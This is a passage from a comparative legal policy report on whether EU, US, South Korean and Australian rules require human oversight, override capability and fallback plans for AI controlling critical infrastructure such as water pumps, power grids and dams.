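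None of these duties mentions AI, but a careful assessment would cover what happens if the AI controller fails, and a plan for resuming the water supply would almost have to include manual operation. The directive therefore comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a fallback plan. It has much less bearing on overrides, because an operator could comply by providing spare pumps and water tankers without considering whether staff can overrule the software. Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from these duties because other laws cover them.

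NIS2 is broader, covering 18 sectors that include waste management, food and much of manufacturing. It generally applies to organisations in these sectors with 50 or more staff, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It also covers every operator named under the CER Directive, whatever its size, and governments can add smaller organisations whose failure would seriously affect public safety. A medium-sized water company that no ministry has named can therefore still have cybersecurity duties.

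The NIS2 duties include handling incidents, securing the supply chain, and business continuity measures such as backups and disaster recovery. They also cover failures that no attacker caused, since NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data or services. An AI controller crash that stops the pumps would probably qualify. It is harder to say whether a controller that keeps running but makes bad decisions would, because the network is working as intended. NIS2 is therefore a sound basis for requiring a fallback, but a weak one for requiring an override.

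Some sector rules are more specific. EU rules on electricity emergencies require each transmission grid operator to have a plan for restoring power after a blackout, and a second control room in a different place that it can move its work to within three hours. The Seveso III Directive on major accidents covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances, so it applies to a refinery even if no government has decided that the refinery is important. The largest such sites need an internal emergency plan, but its purpose is to contain an accident, not to keep fuel flowing.

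Machinery law comes closest to requiring a general override. It requires most machines, including the pumps in a small water works, to have an emergency stop. This stops the pump rather than the AI, so pressing it protects the water main but cuts off the supply, unless the equipment also has a manual mode.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Override | Fallback plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of covered systems | Yes | Only where risk management makes a backup necessary |
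| CER Directive | Most named operators | Only if the operator's own assessment points to one | Yes, to resume the service |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Doubtful | Yes, for network and information systems |
| Electricity emergency rules | Transmission grid operators | Not specifically | Yes, including a second control room |
| Seveso III Directive | Sites with large amounts of dangerous substances | Through safe operating procedures | For accidents, not for the service |
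| Machinery law | Makers of machines | Emergency stop on the machine | No |

For a large named utility with a covered system, the AI Act requires an override and the other laws require a fallback plan. If the Commission's exclusion holds, the utility's night-time pump optimiser still has a fallback, but no guaranteed override except the emergency stop.

The small utility in the mountain valley is in the weakest position. It is probably too small for NIS2 to cover unless the government adds it. Drinking water law will require it to assess and manage risks in its supply system, with a first deadline in January 2029, but mainly to keep the water clean. One duty in the AI Act does apply to it, as to every organisation that uses AI. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of the technology, although since July 2026 the Act has stated that nobody has to guarantee any particular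 level. The vendor will also have to meet the security requirements that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets for products with digital elements, whoever buys them.

### Does one oversight duty suit every sector?

Article 14 sets the same human oversight requirements for AI used in a water main, a motorway tunnel or a data centre. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that oversight should vary. They describe four modes, ranging from automatic operation within fixed limits to people setting the goals in a crisis, and suggest which mode fits the robots, drones and other physical AI used in each group of sectors.

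Their suggestions are similar for every sector except health and space. In transport, water, digital infrastructure and food, they recommend a supervisor who can interrupt routine work, and a person's approval for decisions with serious consequences. Their suggestions for energy are much the same. They would make human approval the default in hospitals, because a single error can kill. They accept full automation for routine operation in space, where signals can take too long for anyone to step in. Point 2 covers neither health nor space, although EU law on medical devices makes some hospital AI high-risk.

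On this evidence, the right mode of oversight depends more on the task than on the sector. One utility may need all four modes: automatic protection that reacts in milliseconds, a supervisor for routine pumping, approval before anyone reconnects a damaged district, and managers who set priorities in a flood. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes or run several at once. A law that set one mode for water and another for electricity would be wrong for some tasks in both sectors.

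Article 14 avoids that mistake because it requires that human overseers have certain abilities but doesn't prescribe a mode of oversight. In their terms, it roughly guarantees a supervisor who can interrupt the system. That is probably a sensible minimum for routine operation, but they recommend more for restoring service after a failure, when the AI would need approval to act. Legislators could require approval for a short list of decisions in any sector, much as they already do for biometric matches.

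This calls for caution because the four modes come from a review of other research rather than a comparison of how often each one fails. Approval also has drawbacks. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can exhaust operators and delay their responses. A tired engineer who approves every request adds very little safety.

They also draw on international technical standards to suggest that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. The AI Act has no such time requirement. Article 14 requires that someone can stop the controller, but not that anyone can take over before the reservoir runs dry.

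The European standards that are supposed to fill in such details are late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard for human oversight was still a confidential working draft early in the year, and that the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The paper's main concern is AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little human involvement. A supervisor can stop an agent and still not know which of its earlier steps to undo. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A vendor could not lawfully put such an agent on the market in 2028 as a safety component for the city's water network, but on the Commission's reading it could sell the same agent to the valley.

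## Where the US list triggers AI duties and where it does not

In the EU, when a government names an operator as critical, that operator's AI can come under binding oversight duties. No US federal law does this to private companies. Federal agencies have used the list of 16 critical sectors to decide whom to advise about AI and which risks to study, but a company has no AI duties just because it belongs to a listed sector. Existing binding rules depend on other things, such as whether the government itself runs the AI, how much power a control room handles, or whether a state has listed the type of facility.

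### Voluntary advice for all 16 sectors

The broadest federal document is the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". DHS announced it on 14 November 2024 as a set of voluntary recommendations, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It covers every sector on the list and proposes responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Alejandro Mayorkas, then DHS secretary, said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and that companies would decide whether to adopt the framework, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

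The framework recommends that owners and operators keep people appropriately involved in consequential decisions, but a company that ignores it breaks no rule. A water company that followed it would probably have someone supervising its AI pump controller, though the company itself judges which decisions are consequential and how much involvement is appropriate. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, found the guidance more targeted and practical than earlier federal documents on AI.

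The framework has also lost most of its institutional support. DHS wrote it with an advisory board created under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order and the department dismissed its advisory boards. CISA still lists the framework on its *Partner AI Publications* page, but the listing doesn't show that anyone in government is still promoting it.

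In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and elsewhere issued more specific guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers and instruments that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep a person in the decision loop and not to let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions. They recommend designing systems so that the AI can fail without interrupting critical operations, and accounting for such failures in safety and incident plans. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops working.

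This advice goes further than the EU's AI Act on fallback. A court or regulator might refer to it when judging whether a company had been careful, but no agency can fine a company for disregarding it.

### Seventeen risk assessments, none complete

To impose duties, a government would first need to know where AI is dangerous. The 2023 order required each sector's lead agency to assess this by January 2024 and every year after that. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the first round of 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

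The auditors drew six activities from federal policies and guidance, checked every assessment against them, and interviewed officials about the process. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*, these included documenting the method, identifying how the sector uses AI, identifying potential risks, evaluating the level of risk, and identifying ways to reduce it. The sixth was matching those remedies to the risks.

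None of the 17 assessments fully covered all six. Every assessment identified uses of AI, such as monitoring and surveillance, but most did not fully identify the risks, including how likely they were. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure combining the size of the harm with its probability. As a result, no agency could fully match its remedies to its risks. Such an agency might know that water companies use AI both to control pumps and to answer customers, but it would have no worked-out basis for supervising pump control more strictly.

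The agencies had only 90 days, and in its initial guidance DHS did not ask for everything that GAO later looked for. So the poor results probably reflect the instructions more than the agencies' competence. DHS issued a new template in August 2024 that closed some of the gaps but still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the rest quickly, before the second round of assessments in January 2025.

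Less than five weeks after GAO published its report, the president revoked the order that required those assessments. The recommendation is still open. DHS told GAO that the pause in work under NSM-22 had delayed action on it. In February 2026 the department estimated that it would finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act quickly.

### AI that the government runs itself

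One federal document attaches binding AI duties to infrastructure, but it binds only federal agencies. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI that agencies develop, buy or use, including through contractors, but not national security systems.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it handles safety-critical functions in places such as dams, electricity grids and traffic control systems, unless they document why a particular use doesn't meet the definition. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced referred directly to the sectors in PPD-21, President Obama's 2013 directive. M-25-21 instead describes functions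 and gives examples, so agencies no longer have to consult the sector list.

An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight and intervention suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using systems that fall short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

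This oversight duty matters because the federal government runs a good deal of infrastructure. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation together operate hundreds of dams. If the bureau installed an AI system to open spillway gates, the bureau would need someone able to intervene. A private power company that installed the same software at the next dam downstream would have no duty under the memo, although the same towns lie below both dams. The company's hydropower licence would normally require an emergency plan, but not a person in charge of the software.

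The fail-safe requirement is narrower than a requirement to have a fallback plan. An AI gate controller that stops with the gates in a safe position meets it, even if no one on site still knows how to operate the gates by hand.

### The electricity grid's thresholds

Private operators do face binding rules in some sectors. The rules for the electricity grid use a threshold instead of a list of names. Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in 2005, two years after the blackout that began with unnoticed faults in Ohio. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

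Several thresholds determine which requirements apply to a company's software. The 2005 law covers the interconnected bulk power system and excludes local distribution. The standards generally apply to equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more, with listed exceptions that add some equipment and exclude other equipment. They normally cover single generating units above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) and whole plants above 75. After disturbances involving solar farms, regulators extended coverage to many wind, solar and battery sites of 20 megavolt-amperes or more.

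The cybersecurity standards then sort what remains into high, medium and low impact. The high class includes control centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation. The medium class generally includes power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more at one location and substations at 500 kilovolts. Most other facilities are in the low class, which has few requirements.

Finally, the company has to decide which of its computers count. A device counts if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the reliable operation of the grid depends on. Companies must ignore redundancy, so the device counts even if a spare transformer or a second line could replace the affected equipment.

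The European Commission's draft guidelines take the opposite approach to backups. Under the American rule, a device's classification remains correct even if a backup later fails or disappears.

The two systems would treat some tools similarly. An AI forecast of tomorrow's demand probably falls outside the American cybersecurity standards, since an error in it would rarely damage anything within 15 minutes, and the Commission excludes demand forecasts too. The systems differ on warnings, because the Commission excludes a tool that only warns a control room of outages, while a separate American standard requires grid operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm system itself has failed. Such a monitor might have alerted the Ohio operators an hour sooner.

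None of these requirements mentions AI or gives staff a specific right to override it. They come close indirectly, because the operators at the main control desks must hold a NERC certificate and their companies must act to keep the grid reliable, which would be hard to do with software that nobody could overrule. The standards are stricter on fallback than the AI Act. The organisations that run the transmission grid must be able to move to backup control within two hours if they lose a control centre, and must test this every year, including at least two hours running on the backup.

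These thresholds are easy to check, and no ministry has to name anyone. Their drawback is that they measure importance to the national grid. A city utility that uses AI to switch neighbourhood circuits may cut off a hospital without affecting the bulk power system, so its software is left to state law and local regulators.

The rule for water systems has a much lower threshold but is weaker. Federal law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to write emergency response plans. In the United States, the valley utility with 9,000 customers would have to do both, regardless of how important the government considered it, but it would not need an override.

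### Montana removes the off switch

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the clearest American law that ties an AI duty to a list of infrastructure, though its main purpose was to restrict regulation. It treats owning and using computing technology as part of the constitutional rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction on lawful use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, the strictest test American courts apply.

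Senator Daniel Zolnikov's original bill nevertheless required an override and a fallback for every AI system that wholly or partly controlled a listed critical infrastructure facility. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, it had to consider any disruption this might cause. It also had to have a fallback plan for operating without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year.

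None of this survived. The version that Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025 requires only a "risk management policy". As enacted, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the duty has these features:

- It arises only "after deploying the system", and the law gives no deadline.
- The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It doesn't have to follow that standard.
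- A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The law doesn't specify that the federal plan has to deal with AI, so a water company might argue that its general emergency plan is enough.

The Act the Montana Legislature passed names no regulator to check these policies and sets no penalty for failing to write one. The amendments also replaced shutdown capability with the risk management policy in the list of examples of a compelling government interest. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try to justify requiring shutdown capability, but it would have to meet the strict test without a statutory example to support it.

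The duty also applies only to "critical" AI. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), this means a system designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in making one. The Act never defines a consequential decision, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) points out. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reads the duty as covering critical decisions at facilities vital to the public.

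The Montana duty can also be read more narrowly, though less naturally. "Consequential decision" is a term from laws on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, used it for decisions about a person's access to things such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. In that sense, stopping a pump isn't a consequential decision, and the duty would hardly ever apply to the systems that control infrastructure. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that left the section with almost no effect, but the wording allows the argument.

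Montana's exclusions narrow the duty further. Four closely follow the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, but Montana left out the EU's condition of proper human review for software that detects patterns in decisions. It also excluded software that gives recommendations in ordinary language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A chatbot that recommends which valve a control room should close could therefore fall outside the duty.

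### A list from a trespass law

Montana's definition of a facility is much broader. The Act borrows it from a 2021 law on trespass at critical infrastructure, now in the Montana Code Annotated under minerals, oil and gas. That law lists 22 types of site, including refineries, substations, water treatment plants, pump stations, rail yards, dams regulated by any level of government, television transmitters, prisons and steelworks with electric arc furnaces. It also repeats the federal definition of critical infrastructure, but a listed facility doesn't have to meet that definition's "debilitating impact" test. The law sets no minimum size, and no official designates the operators.

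A Montana utility with 9,000 customers would count as critical infrastructure because it has a pump station, while on the European Commission's reading an identical European utility would count only if its government had named it. Montana's duty is weak, though. If deciding to stop a pump is consequential, the utility only has to write a policy at some point after installing its AI controller.

The list also reflects its origins in trespass law in other ways. In 2021 the listed sites counted only if they had a complete fence or clear signs forbidding entry, according to the Montana Legislature. That made sense for trespass, because people need to know where they may not go. The condition no longer applies to the 22 listed types, but it still applies to certain pipelines, tanks, railway facilities and other sites. In unusual cases, an operator's AI duty could therefore depend on whether a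 site has a sign.

The list also includes facilities regulated under the federal chemical security programme. That programme lapsed in 2023, so the entry now covers nothing, though most chemical plants would still count under another entry. The list leaves out hospitals, banks, airports and data centres. A right-to-compute law therefore puts no duty on a data centre's owner for the AI that controls the building's cooling, even though it protects the owner from regulation.

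### Bills that followed Montana

Other legislatures took up the right to compute more readily than the duty on operators. ALEC, a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators, based its model *Right to Compute Act* on Montana's law but left out the section that requires operators to have a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. The model act mentions such policies only as an example of a compelling government interest.

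Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five right-to-compute proposals, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on the ALEC model. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds a proposal in South Dakota and one in Idaho that stalled in committee. One of the New Hampshire proposals went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

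Ohio's version keeps the duty and improves on it. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as a House committee amended it, would require anyone whose AI controls a critical infrastructure facility, even in part, to adopt a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy would have to conform to a recognised standard, while Montana only requires the policy to take one into account. The bill also drops the "consequential decision" test. It exempts procedural or preparatory tools, cybersecurity tools, and systems that only carry out decisions a person has already made.

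The Ohio bill would probably cover an AI pump controller, since the controller makes its own decisions. The bill doesn't mention human oversight, an off switch or a fallback plan, though the NIST framework encourages all of them. Ohio also takes its list of facilities from its criminal trespass law. The bill repeats an apparent mistake in Montana's Act, which cites international standard "4200" when the standard for managing AI is 42001. The committee reported the bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), and both chambers still had to vote on it.

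### California's SB 833

California came closest to tying a human oversight requirement to the federal list. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 began in 2025 as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) preserves the bill's several versions, each of which changed who or what the bill covered.

By late March, the bill had replaced its prohibition with a duty on state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure. They would have had to monitor their AI in real time and have a person approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure used the federal "debilitating impact" wording but gave only six sectors as examples. Water was not among them, although California runs one of the largest water supply systems in the country. The bill exempted existing automated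 systems if human oversight would cause a pause that destabilised them. This version passed the Senate 37 to 0, and nobody had registered opposition by 23 May.

Opposition came after the bill gained a second part, which by July required any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report AI failures to the state. Deadlines ranged from four hours, for an ongoing urgent threat to public safety, to 14 days. Reportable events included any disruption of more than an hour and any failure that needed manual intervention to restore service. The fine was at most $500 for each week of delay.

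TechNet, a technology trade group, led the objections, joined by the state Chamber of Commerce and two other industry associations. The bankers' association opposed the bill unless amended. Opponents argued that the state might not be able to protect confidential reports, that short deadlines would distract companies from fixing the problem, and that a company that didn't operate the system could not know what had happened in it. The last objection is fair, because the deadline ran from when the operator knew or should have known of the failure. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules, partly because they might conflict with other bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) concluded that removing them seemed to have met the opponents' main concern.

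The committee's July version replaced the six sectors with the 16 on the federal list. It applied to any AI or automated decision system that a state agency used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to infrastructure. This scope was much broader than the EU's "safety component" and would have included a night-time pump optimiser. Each agency had to appoint at least one trained person to run the oversight arrangements and assess its systems every year.

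A new exception would have limited the bill's effect. If oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to a system, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Approval would disrupt almost any AI that acts within seconds, so this strictest duty would mostly have applied to slower planning tools. The bill didn't require an override or a fallback plan for the systems under periodic review.

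The bill also covered only state agencies, while most Californian infrastructure belongs to private companies, cities and local districts. The committee's examples included the California Independent System Operator, which manages the state's high-voltage grid and was about to become the first North American grid operator to use AI to manage outages. It is a non-profit corporation, so it was probably not a "state agency" under the bill. The Senate's analysis cited Pacific Gas and Electric, which uses AI to search technical documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but the company was not a state agency either.

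State agencies would also have had to recognise their own covered systems, and their record on this is poor. When the California Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, all 198 that replied reported having none. The survey's definition mostly concerned decisions about individuals, which may partly explain the result, but the committee still found it hard to reconcile with the state's growing use of AI.

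Cost probably did more to stop the bill than the technology companies did. In May 2025 the Department of Technology expected to spend about $933,000 a year on training and tracking. By August it was asking for $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services wanted $4.6 million for the first year. The committee thought the total cost to all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's fire department reported that it already had people overseeing its AI but couldn't estimate the cost.

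The bill then waited in committee for a year, past its proposed start date of 1 July 2026. On 13 August 2026 the committee held it, which ended its chances for the two-year session. A 2024 California law on generative AI remains in force and requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, and to send the legislature a summary every year.

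| Instrument | Who has the duty | What counts as infrastructure | Human oversight | Override | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS framework, 2024 | Nobody (voluntary) | The 16 sectors | Advised | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| CISA control-system guidance, 2025 | Nobody (voluntary) | Industrial control systems | Advised | Advised, through human control | Advised |
| M-25-21, 2025 | Federal agencies | Safety-critical functions | Required | Required, as intervention | Fail-safe where practicable |
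| Grid reliability standards | Companies above set thresholds | Bulk power system | Certified staff | Indirect | Backup control, tested yearly |
| Montana bill as introduced | Any deployer | Trespass-law list | Return to human control | Required | Required, tested yearly |
| Montana law as enacted | Deployers of "critical" AI | Trespass-law list | No | No | No |
| Ohio bill, June 2026 | Anyone whose AI controls a facility | Trespass-law list | No | No | No |
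| California SB 833, July 2025 | State agencies | The 16 sectors, as examples | Approval or periodic review | By refusing approval | No |

### Federal pressure on state laws

Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to limit state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also made some federal broadband money depend on states' AI policies.

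An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, and states have kept legislating. By 1 July, more than half of the states had enacted a total of more than 100 new AI laws (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

The Montana and California measures are poor targets for this campaign. Montana's duty already gives way to federal requirements, and it is part of a law the administration would probably like. The order also called for a proposed federal statute that would override state AI laws but exempt states' own purchase and use of AI, which would have covered California's SB 833. That exemption would not protect a state that revived Montana's abandoned off-switch rule for private operators.

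## Other ways to draw the boundary: South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and China

Under the European Commission's interpretation, the AI Act's oversight duties can apply to AI on a power company's network only after a government has named the company. Four other countries use different criteria. South Korea lists uses of AI and names no operators. Australia uses customer numbers and megawatts. The United Kingdom also uses customer numbers, and keeps a separate list of important sectors that has little legal effect. In China, regulators identify the important systems and don't publish the results. Of the four, only South Korea has a law that requires human oversight of AI because of its use in infrastructure.

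### South Korea: listing uses instead of operators

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places duties on "high-impact AI". According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and works in one of ten areas, which include energy supply, the production of drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities and transport. A presidential decree can add more areas.

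Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, nobody has to name the operator, and the operator's size isn't part of the definition. Korean ministries already designate critical information and communications facilities under a 2001 law. Legislators could have used that list, but the Act doesn't use it.

The Korean areas also cover different infrastructure from the EU's. The Act uses the Energy Act's definition of energy, which covers fuel, heat and electricity, so AI in an oil refinery can qualify. Transport includes vehicles, facilities and whole systems, so it covers the railways and ports that the EU left out. The water area is narrower. It covers the "production processes" of drinking water, which include AI at a treatment plant but may not include a pump controller that protects a main several miles downstream. The Korean areas leave out data centres and telephone networks.

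The company that supplies an AI system first decides whether the system is high-impact. It can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the decision, but it doesn't have to. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's guideline gives criteria and example cases for each area, and the ministry can consult an expert committee before it confirms. The ministry revised the guideline on 29 January 2026, a week after the law took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines*, 2026).

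The risk test leaves a lot to judgement. Under an earlier version of the guideline, which the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee described in *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), companies were to weigh what kind of right or interest was at stake, how far the AI raised the risk to it, the system's benefits, and whether society accepts the system. The vendor of a grid controller could therefore argue that shorter power cuts count in its favour. The EU's classification does not weigh benefits, so a safety component is classified the same way however useful it is.

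Korea's boundary may also include tools that the Commission excludes. A practitioner's checklist, *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), suggests asking whether the AI influences major decisions or operations in energy supply. The grid imbalance forecast that the Commission excludes would easily meet this criterion, and its classification would then depend on the risk test.

### What Korean oversight amounts to

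Article 34 of the Act requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI. The ministry sets out the details in a notice and explains them in a guideline for businesses, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*. During development, a company should set criteria for when a person can intervene and provide a way to do so immediately, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is running, the company should check regularly for errors and declining performance, and train people in what the system can and can't do. Oversight doesn't have to be around the clock, and existing staff can do it.

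The company must also keep its records for five years and post the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI, at its premises or online. A Korean company may therefore have to tell the public who can switch off a grid controller, which is unusually open for infrastructure. The European Commission, by contrast, worried that a software tender might reveal which utilities are critical.

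The emergency stop has less legal force than the guideline's checklists suggest. The Act makes human supervision compulsory, but the minister can only recommend that companies follow the details in the notice, and the guideline isn't binding. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies need only make an effort to assess the AI's effects on fundamental rights. A company with poor oversight can be fined only if it ignores an order to fix the problem, and the maximum is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as a death.

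The guideline gives less attention to fallback. Its sample forms include handing control to a person when the AI's output keeps crossing a safety threshold, and returning to an earlier version of the model after a fault. Neither measure would ensure that a utility's staff could run the network by hand.

It is also unclear who owes these duties when a utility uses AI on its own network. The Act covers businesses that develop and supply AI, and businesses that use it to provide an AI product or service. Under the guideline, a company that buys a system and only operates it needs a risk management plan, but can adopt the developer's if it makes no major change to the system. The decree extends this option to explanations and user protection, but not to human supervision.

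A power distributor sells electricity, not an AI service, so under the Act's definitions it looks more like a "user", which has no duties under Article 34. The households it supplies look like "affected persons". If so, the vendor must provide a way to intervene, but the distributor doesn't have to keep anyone on shift who knows how to use it. A distributor that wrote its own software might have no duties at all, because it would not be supplying AI to anyone. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the provider's duties.

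In a talk on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves unclear who must manage which AI. Kang also argued that the law offers too little help in settling responsibility and compensation when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The Korean design has drawn two opposite complaints. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, objected to how the draft decree would decide which systems are high-impact and wanted more precise definitions. Civil society groups complained that the definition was far too narrow and the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. Both complaints can be right, because almost any AI in the energy business passes the first test, so a cautious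 vendor may comply unnecessarily, while a bold one can use the second test to exempt itself.

Cho (2026) found in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that companies still disagreed about the test eight months after the law took effect. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September. The largest topic that Cho reports, with 212 queries, was the duty to tell people about AI and label its output, rather than high-impact AI.

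Some Korean legislators now want designation as well. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August to amend the Act. One would let the state designate AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, partly to protect core infrastructure. Another would require companies to set in advance what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems.

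### Australia: counting customers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) defines critical infrastructure by type of asset, with separate definitions for electricity, ports, gas, liquid fuel and others (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022 compilation). The bill that expanded the Act had 22 asset classes, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical infrastructure asset definition rules paper*.

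Many of Australia's definitions set a numerical threshold. An electricity network counts as critical if it ultimately serves at least 100,000 customers. Under the definition rules (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), a power station counts if it has a capacity of at least 30 megawatts and is connected to a wholesale market, and a smaller one counts if it has a contract to help restart the grid after a blackout. The threshold for public transport is five million passenger journeys a month. The rules list some gas pipelines by name.

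Australian ministers can change some thresholds without going back to Parliament. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* lets the rules set a different threshold for the number of electricity customers (Cyber Policy Portal, 2021). The rules can also exempt a named asset in some classes, such as an individual public transport network (Cyber Policy Portal).

The criteria are public, so a company can work out its own status, but the Act forbids the Department of Home Affairs to publish the register of critical assets that its secretary keeps. The minister can also privately declare an asset critical, even if it falls below a threshold, so a small operator may have duties that its software suppliers don't know about.

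Operators in most of the main classes must have a risk management programme. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must identify hazards that pose a material risk to the asset, and reduce or remove those risks as far as reasonably practicable. The programme covers cyber and information security, staff, supply chains, and physical and natural hazards. Its scope depends on the hazards, whatever technology is involved, and *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) calls the SOCI Act "technology-neutral".

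AI therefore falls under the Act as a source of risk, though the Act has no separate category for it. The programme rules of 2023 treat the accidental manipulation of a critical component as a material risk, which would include an AI controller opening the wrong switch. An operator above the threshold has to consider that risk, but it can choose a mechanical lockout or a second sensor to address it, and the rules don't oblige it to have a person who can overrule the software.

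Gilbert + Tobin thought in about 2024 that lawmakers might add AI standards to the programme. In September 2024 the government proposed ten compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, including human control, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

A programme of this kind also depends on operators knowing which AI tools their staff use. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water. At 26 of the 27, interviewees said that staff were using public AI tools without approval, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so. Administrators with special access to company systems were among them. The interviewees reported no use of AI agents and no safety-critical use, which is reassuring about control rooms. But the interviewees were mostly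 senior people describing their own organisations, and staff on site may have seen more.

The Australian design gives vendors and operators more certainty than the other three. But a network with 101,000 customers has the full set of risk management duties, while one with 99,000 has none. The threshold also doesn't vary by location. The Northern Territory has only about 260,000 people, so a network below the threshold could supply most of its capital.

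### The United Kingdom: two lists

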